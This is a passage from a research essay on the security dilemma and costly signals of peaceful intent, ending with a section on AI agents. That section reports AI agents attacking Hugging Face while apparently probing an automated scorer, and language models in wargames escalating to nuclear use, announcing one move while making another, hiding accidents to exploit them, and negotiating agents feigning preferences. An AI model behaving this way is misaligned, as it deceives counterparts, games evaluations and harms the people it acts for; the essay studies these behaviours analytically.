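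Landau-Wells's participants had to rely on imagination, but a government can also learn about a rival from diplomats, spies and the rival's own complaints. Landau-Wells notes that specific knowledge about a person might compensate for the greater precision required. She also cites psychologists who argue that understanding someone else's mind requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective". Abbe similarly recommends perspective-seeking, in which officials look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong. John Davies's draft of November 1950 was closer to this than to imagination, because he explained Beijing's distrust by pointing to what the Communists had been through.

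### What do people think the rival believes?

Researchers would need two surveys to measure how much people overestimate an adversary's ability to see their peaceful intentions. The first would ask Americans whether their country intends to attack China and what share of Chinese people think it does. The second would ask Chinese people whether they think the United States intends to attack. If Americans guessed that 20% of Chinese people expected an attack and the true figure was 60%, they would have underestimated it by 40 percentage points.

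The experiments on perspective-taking measured things such as how threatened people felt, what policies they wanted, and how well they guessed the worries of fellow Americans. They did not measure whether Americans realise that many Chinese people distrust the United States. Plenty of surveys ask Americans and Chinese what they think of each other, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) has analysed elite and public opinion on security in the two countries. But evidence that Chinese people distrust the United States does not show whether Americans are aware of it.

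Quek came closer in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), summarised on the University of Hong Kong page. In three controlled experiments, some participants could give up resources to show that they were determined, and others had to decide whether to back down. Determined participants were more likely to do so, but they overestimated how often their opponents would back down in response. This error resembles the assumption, although it concerns resolve, as in the British and American cases of 1939 and 1941, rather than peaceful intentions. Participants who gave up resources to show their determination had also recognised that their opponents might doubt it, so the error is closer to the weak form of the assumption than to the strong one.

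Kertzer and four colleagues have measured what officials and other foreign-policy elites believe about their own public's views, rather than an adversary's. For *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), they compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign-policy elite with surveys of 13,687 ordinary Americans between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

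This shows that researchers can measure such beliefs among elites. It also poses a problem for the explanation based on information projection, because the elites misjudged the public mainly by relying on a stereotype of it, and much less by assuming that it thought as they did. If officials think about rival governments in the same way, they may infer what a rival believes from a stereotype (as paranoid, say, or cunning) instead of assuming that it knows what they know. But a foreign government is very different from one's own voters, so the finding may not carry over.

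An experiment could also try to change the belief by truthfully telling half of a group of Americans how many Chinese people expect an American attack. Researchers could then describe a Chinese military build-up to the whole group and ask what explained it. If people reason as A did, the information should make those who had underestimated Chinese fear more willing to attribute the build-up to fear and less willing to attribute it to greed. The survey would also show how many people had underestimated that fear, which would help to interpret Bell and Quek's result.

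### Do the findings apply to leaders?

The participants in these perspective-taking experiments were ordinary citizens. They had no intelligence briefings, and nothing happened if they chose badly, so a president might behave quite differently.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined the results of 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Elites and the public do hold different opinions on foreign policy, but many of these differences come from who belongs to each group, not from the elites' expertise.

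A 2018 experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that members of the Israeli parliament, like the public, treated costly signals as evidence of resolve. How credible a politician found these signals depended much more on the politician's general outlook on foreign policy than on military or political experience. Similarly, when members of the public took an adversary's perspective, their prior beliefs about the adversary determined which way their views shifted.

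Advisers may not catch a leader's mistakes. When Kertzer and three colleagues ran experiments on groups, the groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, including a readiness to assume that others' harmful acts are deliberate. Neither putting one person in charge nor making the group more diverse helped much. In a later experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. A cabinet that misjudges its rival at the start may therefore be harder to correct than a single minister.

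Researchers can also study what officials wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. *The Damocles Delusion* analyses the Cold War records in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of diplomatic documents. It reports that American officials perceived more threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong when their language conveyed a stronger sense of American power. Survey experiments found a similar link among the American public. Researchers could also use such records to study second-order beliefs, by counting how often officials wrote about what Moscow thought of them and checking whether they were right.

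Time pressure may matter too. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combine a time-pressure experiment with a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War officials' language and a case study of Reagan. They argue that intuition favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. This is consistent with the finding that perspective-taking can lead to escalation, because a person can think carefully about an adversary and still start from the belief that it is hostile. If they are right, officials may be less likely to consider a rival's fear in a crisis, when they have little time.

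Even if leaders and citizens share many biases, they might differ in how readily they assume that an adversary can see their country's peaceful intentions. A leader knows what orders he has given, while an ordinary American answering a survey about China has to judge American intentions from speeches and news reports, some of which people in Beijing can also read. If the assumption comes from private knowledge of one's own plans, much as seeing the answer inflated people's estimates in the experiment with the two pictures, surveys of the public could miss much of it.

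Citizens might still make the same mistake out of pride in their country, as Reagan's memoir suggests he did. To separate pride from private knowledge as a cause, researchers could run a war game in which one team receives secret orders not to attack. That team and a neutral observer who has not seen the orders would each estimate how likely the opposing team thinks an attack is. If the team's estimate were much lower than the observer's, private knowledge would be the more likely cause.

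## What can a state do to make peaceful intentions believable?

Suppose A's ministers realise that their neighbour B is frightened, and they want to calm it. B would learn nothing from a promise that A's troops at the frontier will never cross it, because a government that planned to seize B's territory would make the same promise.

Promises of peace can be somewhat believable if a liar would suffer for making them. For example, a leader who campaigns at home on a promise of peace may lose office by breaking it. Otherwise, A has to do something that a greedy government would find too harmful to its own interests.

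### A cut that only a peaceful state would make

Suppose A would gain 4 from being trusted, because B would stand down its reserves and trade would recover. A could earn that trust by disbanding a division. It would lose 2 by doing so if it only wants to hold the passes, but 6 if it wants B's territory, because it would have to give up the attack.

A peaceful A ends up 2 better off if it carries out the cut, and a greedy A ends up 2 worse off. Only a peaceful A carries it out, so B can tell which kind of neighbour it has. But if the cut itself lowers a greedy A's payoff by only 3, a greedy A also ends up better off, by 1. Both kinds then carry out the cut, and B learns nothing from it. In the table, B starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that A is greedy.

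| What A does | Cost if A is peaceful | Cost if A is greedy | Who would do it | B's estimate that A is greedy, once A has done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an announcement | 0 | 0 | Both | 20% |
| Makes a cut that a greedy state can afford | 2 | 3 | Both | 20% |
| Makes a cut that a greedy state cannot afford | 2 | 6 | Only a peaceful A | 0% |
| Makes a cut that nobody can afford | 5 | 9 | Neither | No cut to judge by |

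A cut works as a costly signal only if being trusted is worth more than a peaceful state would lose by making the cut, and less than a greedy state would lose. B also has to know roughly how large those losses are. Trust may be worth more to a greedy state than to a peaceful one, since an unguarded neighbour is easier to attack. If it were worth 7 to a greedy A, even the cut with a loss of 6 would leave A better off.

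The example also shows why a government that thinks its intentions are evident doesn't disband the division. If it holds the strong form of the assumption, it thinks it already has the benefit of 4, so it sees disbanding the division as a loss of 2 with no gain. If it holds the weak form, it expects an announcement to bring the same benefit without the loss.

### How large should the first step be?

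Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that a suitable cut usually exists. They argue that if a concession is safe enough for a frightened state to make, a greedy state can safely make it too, just to appear peaceful. Kydd (2000) replies in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that peaceful states can reassure each other if they are more willing than greedy ones to take risks to cooperate. He has good reason to expect that they are, because both kinds of state suffer if someone takes advantage of their restraint, but only the greedy kind also gives up a chance to take advantage of someone else.

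In Kydd's two-round model, the players first cooperate or compete over something fairly minor, see what the other did, and then face a more important choice. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned this into a laboratory game with real money. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents if both competed, and nothing if the partner exploited him. A greedy player instead earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner, with the other amounts unchanged. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by a number that set its stakes.

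Suppose the first round has the same stakes as the second, and the partner has a one-in-three chance of being peaceful. Cooperating costs a greedy player 33 cents whatever the partner does. A peaceful player gains 33 cents by cooperating with a peaceful partner and loses 33 cents with a greedy one, for an average cost of 11 cents. Being trusted in the second round is worth 67 cents if the partner is peaceful and nothing otherwise, or 22 cents on average. The average costs of 11 and 33 cents and the average benefit of 22 cents are in the same proportion as the 2, 6 and 4 of the earlier example, so again only the peaceful player should cooperate.

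If the first-round stakes fall to 0.4, cooperation costs a greedy player only 13 cents, and some greedy players will pay that to deceive a partner. If the stakes double, the peaceful player's cost rises to 22 cents and cooperation is no longer worth the risk. Writing *t* for the chance that the partner is peaceful, and taking *t* to be below one half, the first round separates the two types when

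2t < stakes < 2t / (1 − 2t)

Some stakes always satisfy this, and Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range shrinks quickly as *t* falls. When *t* is a third, the stakes can be from 0.67 to 2, but when *t* is 10%, they have to be between 0.20 and 0.25. Two deeply suspicious governments would each have to choose a first step of almost exactly the right size, without knowing how much the other trusted them.

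### Strangers playing for money

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, over 18 sessions. In each game, a computer paired players at random. Players learned their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was either a third, a half or two-thirds. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

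The signals worked roughly as Kydd's theory predicts. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were peaceful, compared with nearly 85% when the stakes were highest. Players noticed this and trusted a partner more if the partner had cooperated at higher stakes. In the second round, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

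However, they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicts that two peaceful players will always end up cooperating. In the experiment, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%, or 54% among pairs who began with high trust. When initial trust was low, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes.

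Some of this caution cost the players money. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, a peaceful player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by competing, given how others in the experiment behaved. Yet when cooperation was the better choice, peaceful players competed 43% of the time. Those who competed guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes think that some people assume the worst by temperament, though dislike of risk may also have played a part.

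Foreign ministers have more experience than the undergraduate players and more to lose. They also have a harder task, because nobody tells them the odds that a rival is peaceful or how much the rival would give up to deceive them. The players reported what they thought of their partners but not what they thought their partners believed about *them*, so we can't tell how many of the peaceful players who competed still expected their partners to see that they were peaceful.

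### Gorbachev's cuts

In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which abolished Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. But a greedy Soviet government might have signed it too, because the Soviets' longer-range missiles could still reach the same targets and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that had frightened them.

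Gorbachev went further at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, when he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, together with units trained to force river crossings. The Soviet Union would have badly needed these forces to invade Western Europe, but could more easily spare them if it only wanted to defend itself.

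Kydd argues that Gorbachev won Western trust at the end of the Cold War through costly signals, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. The timing only partly supports him. Reagan said in Moscow at the end of May 1988 that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. By then the INF Treaty was in force or about to be, and Soviet troops had just begun to leave Afghanistan, but Gorbachev did not announce his big cut in conventional forces until six months later. George H. W. Bush, who became president the month after that announcement, was warier than Reagan. He ordered a long policy review, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over. As in the laboratory, the effect of a signal seems to have depended on how much the recipient already trusted the sender.

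The American doubters had a serious argument, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and a greedy government that could no longer afford its army might have cut it to recover its strength. If the divisions were already a burden, a greedy government would have lost much less than 6 by disbanding them. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that any persuasive account has to include economic and social change as well as the two leaders. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, tells the story as one of growing trust. Both can be right, since hardship may explain why Gorbachev wanted to cut his forces without explaining why Americans came to believe him.

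Americans may have cared more about the political risks Soviet leaders took than about their military sacrifices. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine cases of Soviet reassurance and argues that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders had put their own political positions at risk, but not when the leaders could shift the consequences of failure onto the population. This would help explain why Gorbachev's reforms at home impressed foreigners. He freed dissidents and let more Jews emigrate, which upset powerful people in his own party. These reforms gave the United States no military advantage, so he could make them while he still distrusted the Americans.

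### Defensive forces and inspections

Instead of disbanding a division, A could change what its divisions can do. It could get rid of its bridging equipment and long-range artillery and build fortifications in the passes. A government that wanted B's territory would not spend its budget on fortifications. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that if defensive forces look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its choice of weapons is some evidence of its aims.

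The distinction can be hard to draw, as critics of missile defence have shown. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most defences against missiles, because a country that could stop a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first. Glaser also cites the missiles with several warheads that both superpowers deployed later in the Cold War. Each sought safety, but he thinks both would have been safer if neither had deployed them.

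Even purely defensive weapons may alarm a rival that objects to what they protect. Glaser points out that such weapons for Taiwan would look threatening to China, because they might make the island more willing to declare independence and would make it harder for China to coerce or invade it. China could oppose these weapons even if it understood that they were meant only for defense.

B has to be able to see that A has actually given up what it promised to give up. The INF Treaty allowed each side to watch the other destroy its missiles, and American inspectors spent years stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Some measures need little inspection. The buffer zone that Britain proposed on the Yalu in 1950, for example, would have been in plain view.

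Inspectors can count weapons, but they cannot tell what a government plans to do with equipment that has both peaceful and military uses. Booth and Wheeler cite the space policy specialists Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, who wrote in 2006 that "there is nothing China can do to convince American worst-case analysts" that its space technology could never threaten the United States. Inspection can also expose a state's weakness to a third party. Saddam Hussein said he had feared that inspections would reveal Iraq's weakness to Iran.

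### Osgood's series of small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed how a government might begin when neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate. It would announce a modest concession and invite the rival to respond, without making the concession depend on the response. It would then carry out the concession on schedule, in a form the rival could check, and follow it with others even if the rival was slow to reply. The concessions would grow only as the rival reciprocated. Meanwhile, the government would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and would resist any attempt to take advantage.

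A greedy state could easily fake a single small concession, but it would lose more by faking a series. If a peaceful state loses 1 from each cut and a greedy state loses 3, two cuts add up to the losses of 2 and 6 in the original example, as long as B waits for the second cut before fully trusting A. A peaceful A also risks less at a time and can stop if B exploits the first cut.

In June 1963 President John Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. By August the Americans, British and Soviets had signed a treaty banning such tests. Osgood's method seems to have worked here, though the three governments had been discussing a ban for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them all. Gorbachev had less success with a similar step. He halted all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 for about 18 months,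 but the Americans kept testing. American officials complained that he had announced the halt just after finishing a round of tests. If so, the Soviets gave up little at first, though they gave up more the longer the halt lasted.

### An office for the rival's view

To choose a good signal, a government needs some idea of what frightens its rival. In 1982 Jervis proposed an office that would reconstruct the rival's view of the world. He also suggested something governments could adopt more easily, a section in every policy paper on how each option would look to the audiences that mattered. A's ministers would then have had to read about B's likely reaction before they sent the divisions.

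Jervis cites Donald McLachlan's history of naval intelligence, *Room 39*, for the British attempt in the Second World War. The British were trying to beat Germany, though, not to reassure it, so their officers needed to predict where the German navy would attack next but did not need to ask whether German admirals were afraid of Britain.

Other governments have set up units to challenge their own analysts. Israeli military intelligence created one after the surprise attack of 1973, and the CIA created its Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001. These units mostly look for dangers that colleagues have missed, so they guard against trusting a rival too much as well as too little. The Red Cell has occasionally come closer to what Jervis wanted. In a February 2010 memorandum published by WikiLeaks, it asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of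 terrorism. No government seems to have kept a permanent office to study how threatening it looks to a rival, so nobody knows how well one would work.

The American record suggests that such an office could easily fail. Hooker, Jessup and Davies in effect did its work in 1950, as William Burns did from Moscow in 2008, and their superiors went ahead anyway. An office would be most useful to a minister who had not considered the rival's view, and of little use to one who had and still wanted to go ahead. The choice of staff would matter too, since the experiments on perspective-taking suggest that people who see no danger in a policy are poor at guessing why others do.

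Booth and Wheeler put more faith in leaders. They use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a leader's intention and ability to understand the motives behind a rival's military policy and to respond to them. The leader has to see the part fear may play in the rival's behaviour, and "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". Their example is Gorbachev, who began to understand how Soviet forces threatened the West and then offered to remove the most threatening ones.

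This describes well what A's ministers lack, but it is hard to use as advice. The sensibility is much easier to recognise in a leader whose concessions worked than in one who is still deciding whether to make them. Neville Chamberlain also took his rival's grievances seriously, and if Hitler had been satisfied in 1938, historians might now praise Chamberlain's sensibility. The definition does require leaders to perceive the rival's motives correctly, which Chamberlain failed to do, but a leader cannot check in advance whether he has got them right.

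### When the rival is greedy

The main objection to all these measures is that a concession meant to reassure an adversary may encourage it to take more if it is driven by greed rather than fear. The Munich Agreement of 1938 gave Germany the part of Czechoslovakia that held most of the Czechoslovak border fortifications, and Hitler took the rest of the Czech lands six months later.

In Jervis's formula for deterrence, B holds back while its expected gain from attacking is less than the chance of punishment multiplied by the severity. Suppose the severity is 40 and the chance is 35%, so the expected punishment is 14. B could be either of two kinds of neighbour, both of which value seizing the passes at 12. Fear accounts for 9 of the 12 in the first kind and 3 in the second, and greed accounts for the rest. Neither attacks, because 12 is less than 14, so A cannot tell them apart.

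Suppose A then disbands a division, which removes all of B's fear but also lowers the chance of punishment to 20%, so B now expects to lose only 8. The first neighbour values the passes at 3 and is less likely to attack than before. The second still values them at 9, so it attacks. If A had instead built fortifications that removed B's fear while keeping the chance of punishment at 35%, neither neighbour would have attacked. So a government that is unsure about its rival should look first for steps that make the rival safer without making an attack on itself easier.

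Such steps are not always available. Glaser argues that many states are both insecure and greedy, and that restraint alone is too risky with them because any sign of weakness may tempt them. He thinks Russia may be one of these states, fighting in Ukraine both because it believes the country should belong to it and because it feels threatened by NATO. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up on NATO enlargement might only have delayed it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. Glaser also warns against the opposite mistake, which A made, of blaming every threatening move on greed.

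Glaser gives no test for telling an insecure state from a greedy one, despite his subtitle, "How to Know When You're in a Security Dilemma", and he warns against sorting states too rigidly into the two groups. But his argument suggests that a state that wants only security should become less aggressive when it becomes safer, while a greedy state will still want what it wanted before. A could therefore make B safer in a way that gives B no military opening, and see whether B's demands shrink. A could also watch whether B passes up easy gains that would not make it safer.

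The answers will often be unclear. An insecure state may take territory as a buffer, and a patient aggressor may pass up a small gain to wait for a larger one. A mixed state may relax a little and still attack later. A can still act sensibly without certainty by starting with steps it could survive if it has misjudged B, then taking larger ones if B responds.

### Promises about the future

Even if B comes to trust A's present government, B may keep its reserves at the frontier because it fears the next one. Booth and Wheeler point out that China's leaders could trust one American administration not to use missile defences as part of an attack and still have no guarantee about later ones.

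Americans had the same reason for caution about Gorbachev. In August 1991 hardliners in his own government tried to overthrow him, and by the end of the year he had lost power and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Treaties can end too. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

A peaceful government cannot bind its successors completely, but it can lengthen the time they would need to prepare an attack. Soviet troops who had gone home from East Germany would have needed time to return, and Western governments would probably have seen them coming. If A scraps bridging equipment that would take two years to replace, B only needs to be able to see whether A has started replacing it, and does not have to believe anything about A's future rulers.

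## Could AI agents overrate how visible their own restraint is?

Companies and governments have begun to hand some of their dealings to AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools. An agent may negotiate a contract, trade shares or advise officials in a crisis, and the other side may be using an agent too. An agent exercises restraint when it could harm or exploit the other side but holds back. For example, it might decline to demand harsher terms from a supplier it knows is short of cash, or advise a minister against disabling a rival's radar.

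Restraint is legible if the other party can recognise it from what they observe. This is hard because restraint usually looks like doing nothing. A supplier, for example, would have to know that the agent could have demanded harsher terms and isn't just waiting for a better moment to do so.

There is some reason to suspect that agents overrate how legible they are. A language model works from one running text, which holds its operator's instructions, its own reasoning and the messages it has exchanged. The other party sees only the messages and the actions. An agent that loses track of which parts the other party has seen could treat its peaceful instructions as common knowledge, much as people who had seen the answer to a picture puzzle overestimated how many others would find it. (To say that an agent "believes" something here means only that it gives that answer when asked, or acts as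 if it were true.)

An agent's reasons can be very hard to see from outside. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the agents' logs, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked. Hugging Face could hardly have seen that from the attack itself. This does not show that the agents thought anyone could see their motives.

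People who use agents can make the same mistake. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the difference is obvious to him. The assistant picks the more serious reading, and the ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order. In ordinary conversation someone stops to clear up a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, but nobody in this chain does. Abbaschian uses the story as an illustration and does not measure how often agents fail this way.

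### Two agents and a reservoir

Suppose two towns, North and South, draw water from the same reservoir. Each town has an AI agent that runs its pumps and can see how much the other town takes, normally 10 units a day. During a drought, North's council tells its agent to leave water for South when it can. North has two days' supply in its tanks, so its agent stops the pumps for two days. The agent writes in its private reasoning that this will help South through the worst of the heat, but it sends no message.

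South's agent sees only that the pumps have stopped. It knows that rationing starts next week, and that a town fitting bigger pumps would have to shut down the old ones for about two days. A town that wanted to fill its tanks before rationing would therefore begin with a pause like this one. To be safe, South's agent takes 30 units and fills South's tanks first.

North's agent now sees South triple its draw just when North was being generous. If it assumes South's agent knew why the pumps had stopped, it will conclude that South is greedy, as A concluded about B, and may start pumping as fast as it can.

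Silence can look worse from an agent than from a government. *Verification Required* (2026), which describes a testbed for claims that agents make to each other, summarises theory showing that silence becomes suspicious when evidence is easy to provide and check. In 1950 Washington had no reliable channel to Beijing, but North's agent could have explained itself in a second, so South's agent may reasonably wonder why it didn't.

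An explanation alone would have been no more convincing than a promise from A to B. North would have done better with a costly signal, such as piping some of its stored water to South.

North's silence does not prove that its agent made the assumption, because the council may have told the agent to keep its plans confidential. To find out, someone would have to ask the agent how it thought South interpreted the pause.

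### Payne's nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that none of the models in that study de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and that all were prone to arms races.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and recorded much more of their reasoning. In 21 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, then forecast the rival's next move. It then announced an action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, and each learned only afterwards what the other had announced and done.

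The possible moves formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender at −95 to strategic nuclear war at 1,000. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80 and a first tactical nuclear strike 450. The models received descriptions of the steps but not their scores.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a simulated accident raised that choice to the top step.

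In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back more than the other models and lost all four of its games against them. Payne argues that its rivals escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. If so, they could predict its restraint quite well, and this did not help GPT-5.2. But they did not necessarily see it as peaceful. Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer, which suggests that Claude took the restraint for weakness.

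GPT-5.2 does not seem to have assumed that its peaceful intentions were evident. In one game it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", and then continued to hold back.

The forecasts are harder to interpret. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' next moves by 43 points, while Claude overestimated them by 6 and Gemini by 55. The assumption could explain GPT-5.2's error, because an agent that thinks its rival feels safe should expect the rival to hold back. But mirror-imaging could also explain it, since a restrained player may expect others to play as it does. Payne favours mirror-imaging, and points out that GPT-5.2 put Claude's habit of going further than it had announced down to poor self-control, when Claude was often doing it on purpose.

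### What the models did after an accident

The accidents come closest to testing the assumption. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a move up to three steps higher. Only the model whose move was changed received notice that this was an accident, so it had information about its own intentions that its rival could not see, and it had a chance to explain.

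There were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none ever did. The models' private reasoning often rules out the strong form of the assumption as an explanation, though the silence alone would fit it. Claude noted that its rival did not know one escalation had been accidental, and thought this might give cover for a deliberate one. GPT-5.2 wrote after an accident of its own that the rival might now think it unpredictable. Both models understood that the rival did not know about the accident, and hoped to benefit from that.

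In one remark, however, Claude may have assumed that its rival knew something only Claude knew. After an accident in a game against GPT-5.2, Claude worried that it "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate". GPT-5.2 had seen only an escalation, so it had no obvious way to learn of any reluctance. But this is a single sentence from about 780,000 words of reasoning.

The rivals took the accidents for deliberate moves. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, but it was often a sensible guess. Claude's moves in the middle of the ladder went further than it had announced 70% of the time, far more often than accidents could explain.

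Payne's games are also a poor setting for studying misread restraint. One side always began as the aggressor, and any territory one side gained was lost by the other. The briefings described the rival in alarming terms, in one case as having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Neither player was a security-seeking state, so a model would have had good reason to fear its rival even if it could have read the rival's instructions.

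### When restraint is plain to see

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two copies of the same model each chose whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how long the game would last. The game ended if either attacked. An agent did best by attacking when the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, and worst if only the other attacked. In later periods, each agent was shown its own earlier reasoning but never the other's, so its record of the game included both information the other agent had and reasoning the other agent could not know.

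In one version the agents could not communicate, and in another they could send messages. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times, 20 with each of four models.

| Result | Games without messages | Games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent attacked | 28 | 46 |
| One agent attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Both agents attacked | 27 | 7 |

Messages made war less common, but only by reducing the number of games in which both agents attacked. The number of games in which one agent held back and the other attacked stayed about the same, partly because more agents held back, so those that did attack were more likely to face one that held back.

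The timing of the wars makes it unlikely that the agents reassured each other. Chupilkin describes the messages as becoming visible only in later periods, so neither agent could have read anything from the other in the first period, when 33 of the 34 wars with messages began. First-period wars still fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them. The prospect of talking may have made lasting cooperation look more achievable. Or some agents may have held back because they had just written a peaceful message and treated it as already received, which would be very close to the assumption. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

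War was rare in the later periods, when restraint was easy to see. If a game continued past the first period, both agents knew that the other had held back. Only one of the 29 games that got that far without messages ended in war, as did only one of the 47 with messages. Selection must explain some of this, since the models most inclined to attack had already done so. Claude Sonnet never fought in either version, while GPT-5 fought in nearly every game across the whole study. Restraint was also unusually easy to recognise here, because an agent had only two choices, and one that did nothing could at worst be preparing to attack in the next period.

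Attacking a peaceful partner gave the highest payoff in this game, so an agent may have attacked because it was sure that its partner meant no harm. An attack therefore does not show that the attacker misread its partner. Chupilkin also warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as a direct view of a mental state, because it is text that a model generates under instructions.

### Can models tell what others know?

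An agent can hardly judge how it looks to a counterpart unless it can work out what the counterpart believes. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. This is a first-order question, while asking what Anne thinks Sally believes is a second-order one. Asking what South's agent thinks North's agent intends is also second-order, because it concerns one party's belief about another's beliefs or intentions.

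Models' scores on such questions depend heavily on the test. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order version of the Sally story but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. In *XToM* (2025), a test in several languages, most models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, which would be odd if the second-order questions required more reasoning.

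*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Many questions that look higher-order have a shortcut that lets a model answer without following each character's beliefs. On questions written to close off these shortcuts, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order, and people also struggled.

In the same work, a program kept a separate record of what each character had witnessed and looked up the answer there, which raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on fourth-order questions and 38.5 on fifth-order ones. North's agent could keep a similar record of what South has seen. The record would include the stopped pumps but not the council's instruction, which might prompt the agent to send an explanation.

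These story tests are about characters who know different things, so the model has no private information of its own to set aside. Bargaining experiments are a closer test because the agents do have some. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers had private information that led them to want either large or small quantities. Those that wanted small quantities tried to reveal this in 64.7% of their turns on average, compared with 21.9% for those that wanted large ones. Buyers that wanted large quantities pretended to want small ones 13.8% of the time, to stop the seller taking more of the profit, while the others almost never pretended. A buyer would have no reason to reveal or disguise what it wanted if it thought the seller already knew.

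The models in these experiments can sometimes treat private information as private, at least when money is at stake. It is less clear whether they misjudge communication in the ways people do. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that people tend to reveal more than theory predicts and sometimes trust biased messages too much, and says that whether language models share such biases is still under study.

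None of these studies measures whether an agent overestimates how peaceful it looks, and there appears to be no published test that does. Payne came closest by having models rate how well their rivals judged their credibility, but he does not report comparing these ratings with the rivals' actual judgments. His results are online, so someone else could make the comparison, but it would reveal little about peacefulness because a credible player may be credible in its threats.

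### A test that historians cannot run

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would secretly instruct one agent never to attack, then have it play a crisis game against another agent. At several points, they would pause the game and ask the restrained agent how likely its opponent thinks it is to attack, then ask the opponent how likely it thinks such an attack is. If the first answer is 15% and the second is 55%, the restrained agent has overestimated how peaceful it looks by 40 percentage points.

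*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) makes a similar comparison between a model's internal confidence in its answers and the confidence that human readers infer from its words alone. The new test would replace confidence with peaceful intent, and the human readers with another agent.

Asking an agent mid-game how it looks to others might make it more careful and so change how it plays afterwards. Researchers can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent, discarding the copy and letting the original play on. This isn't possible with human leaders, and asking Truman the same question just before his press conference on 16 November 1950 might have changed what he said.

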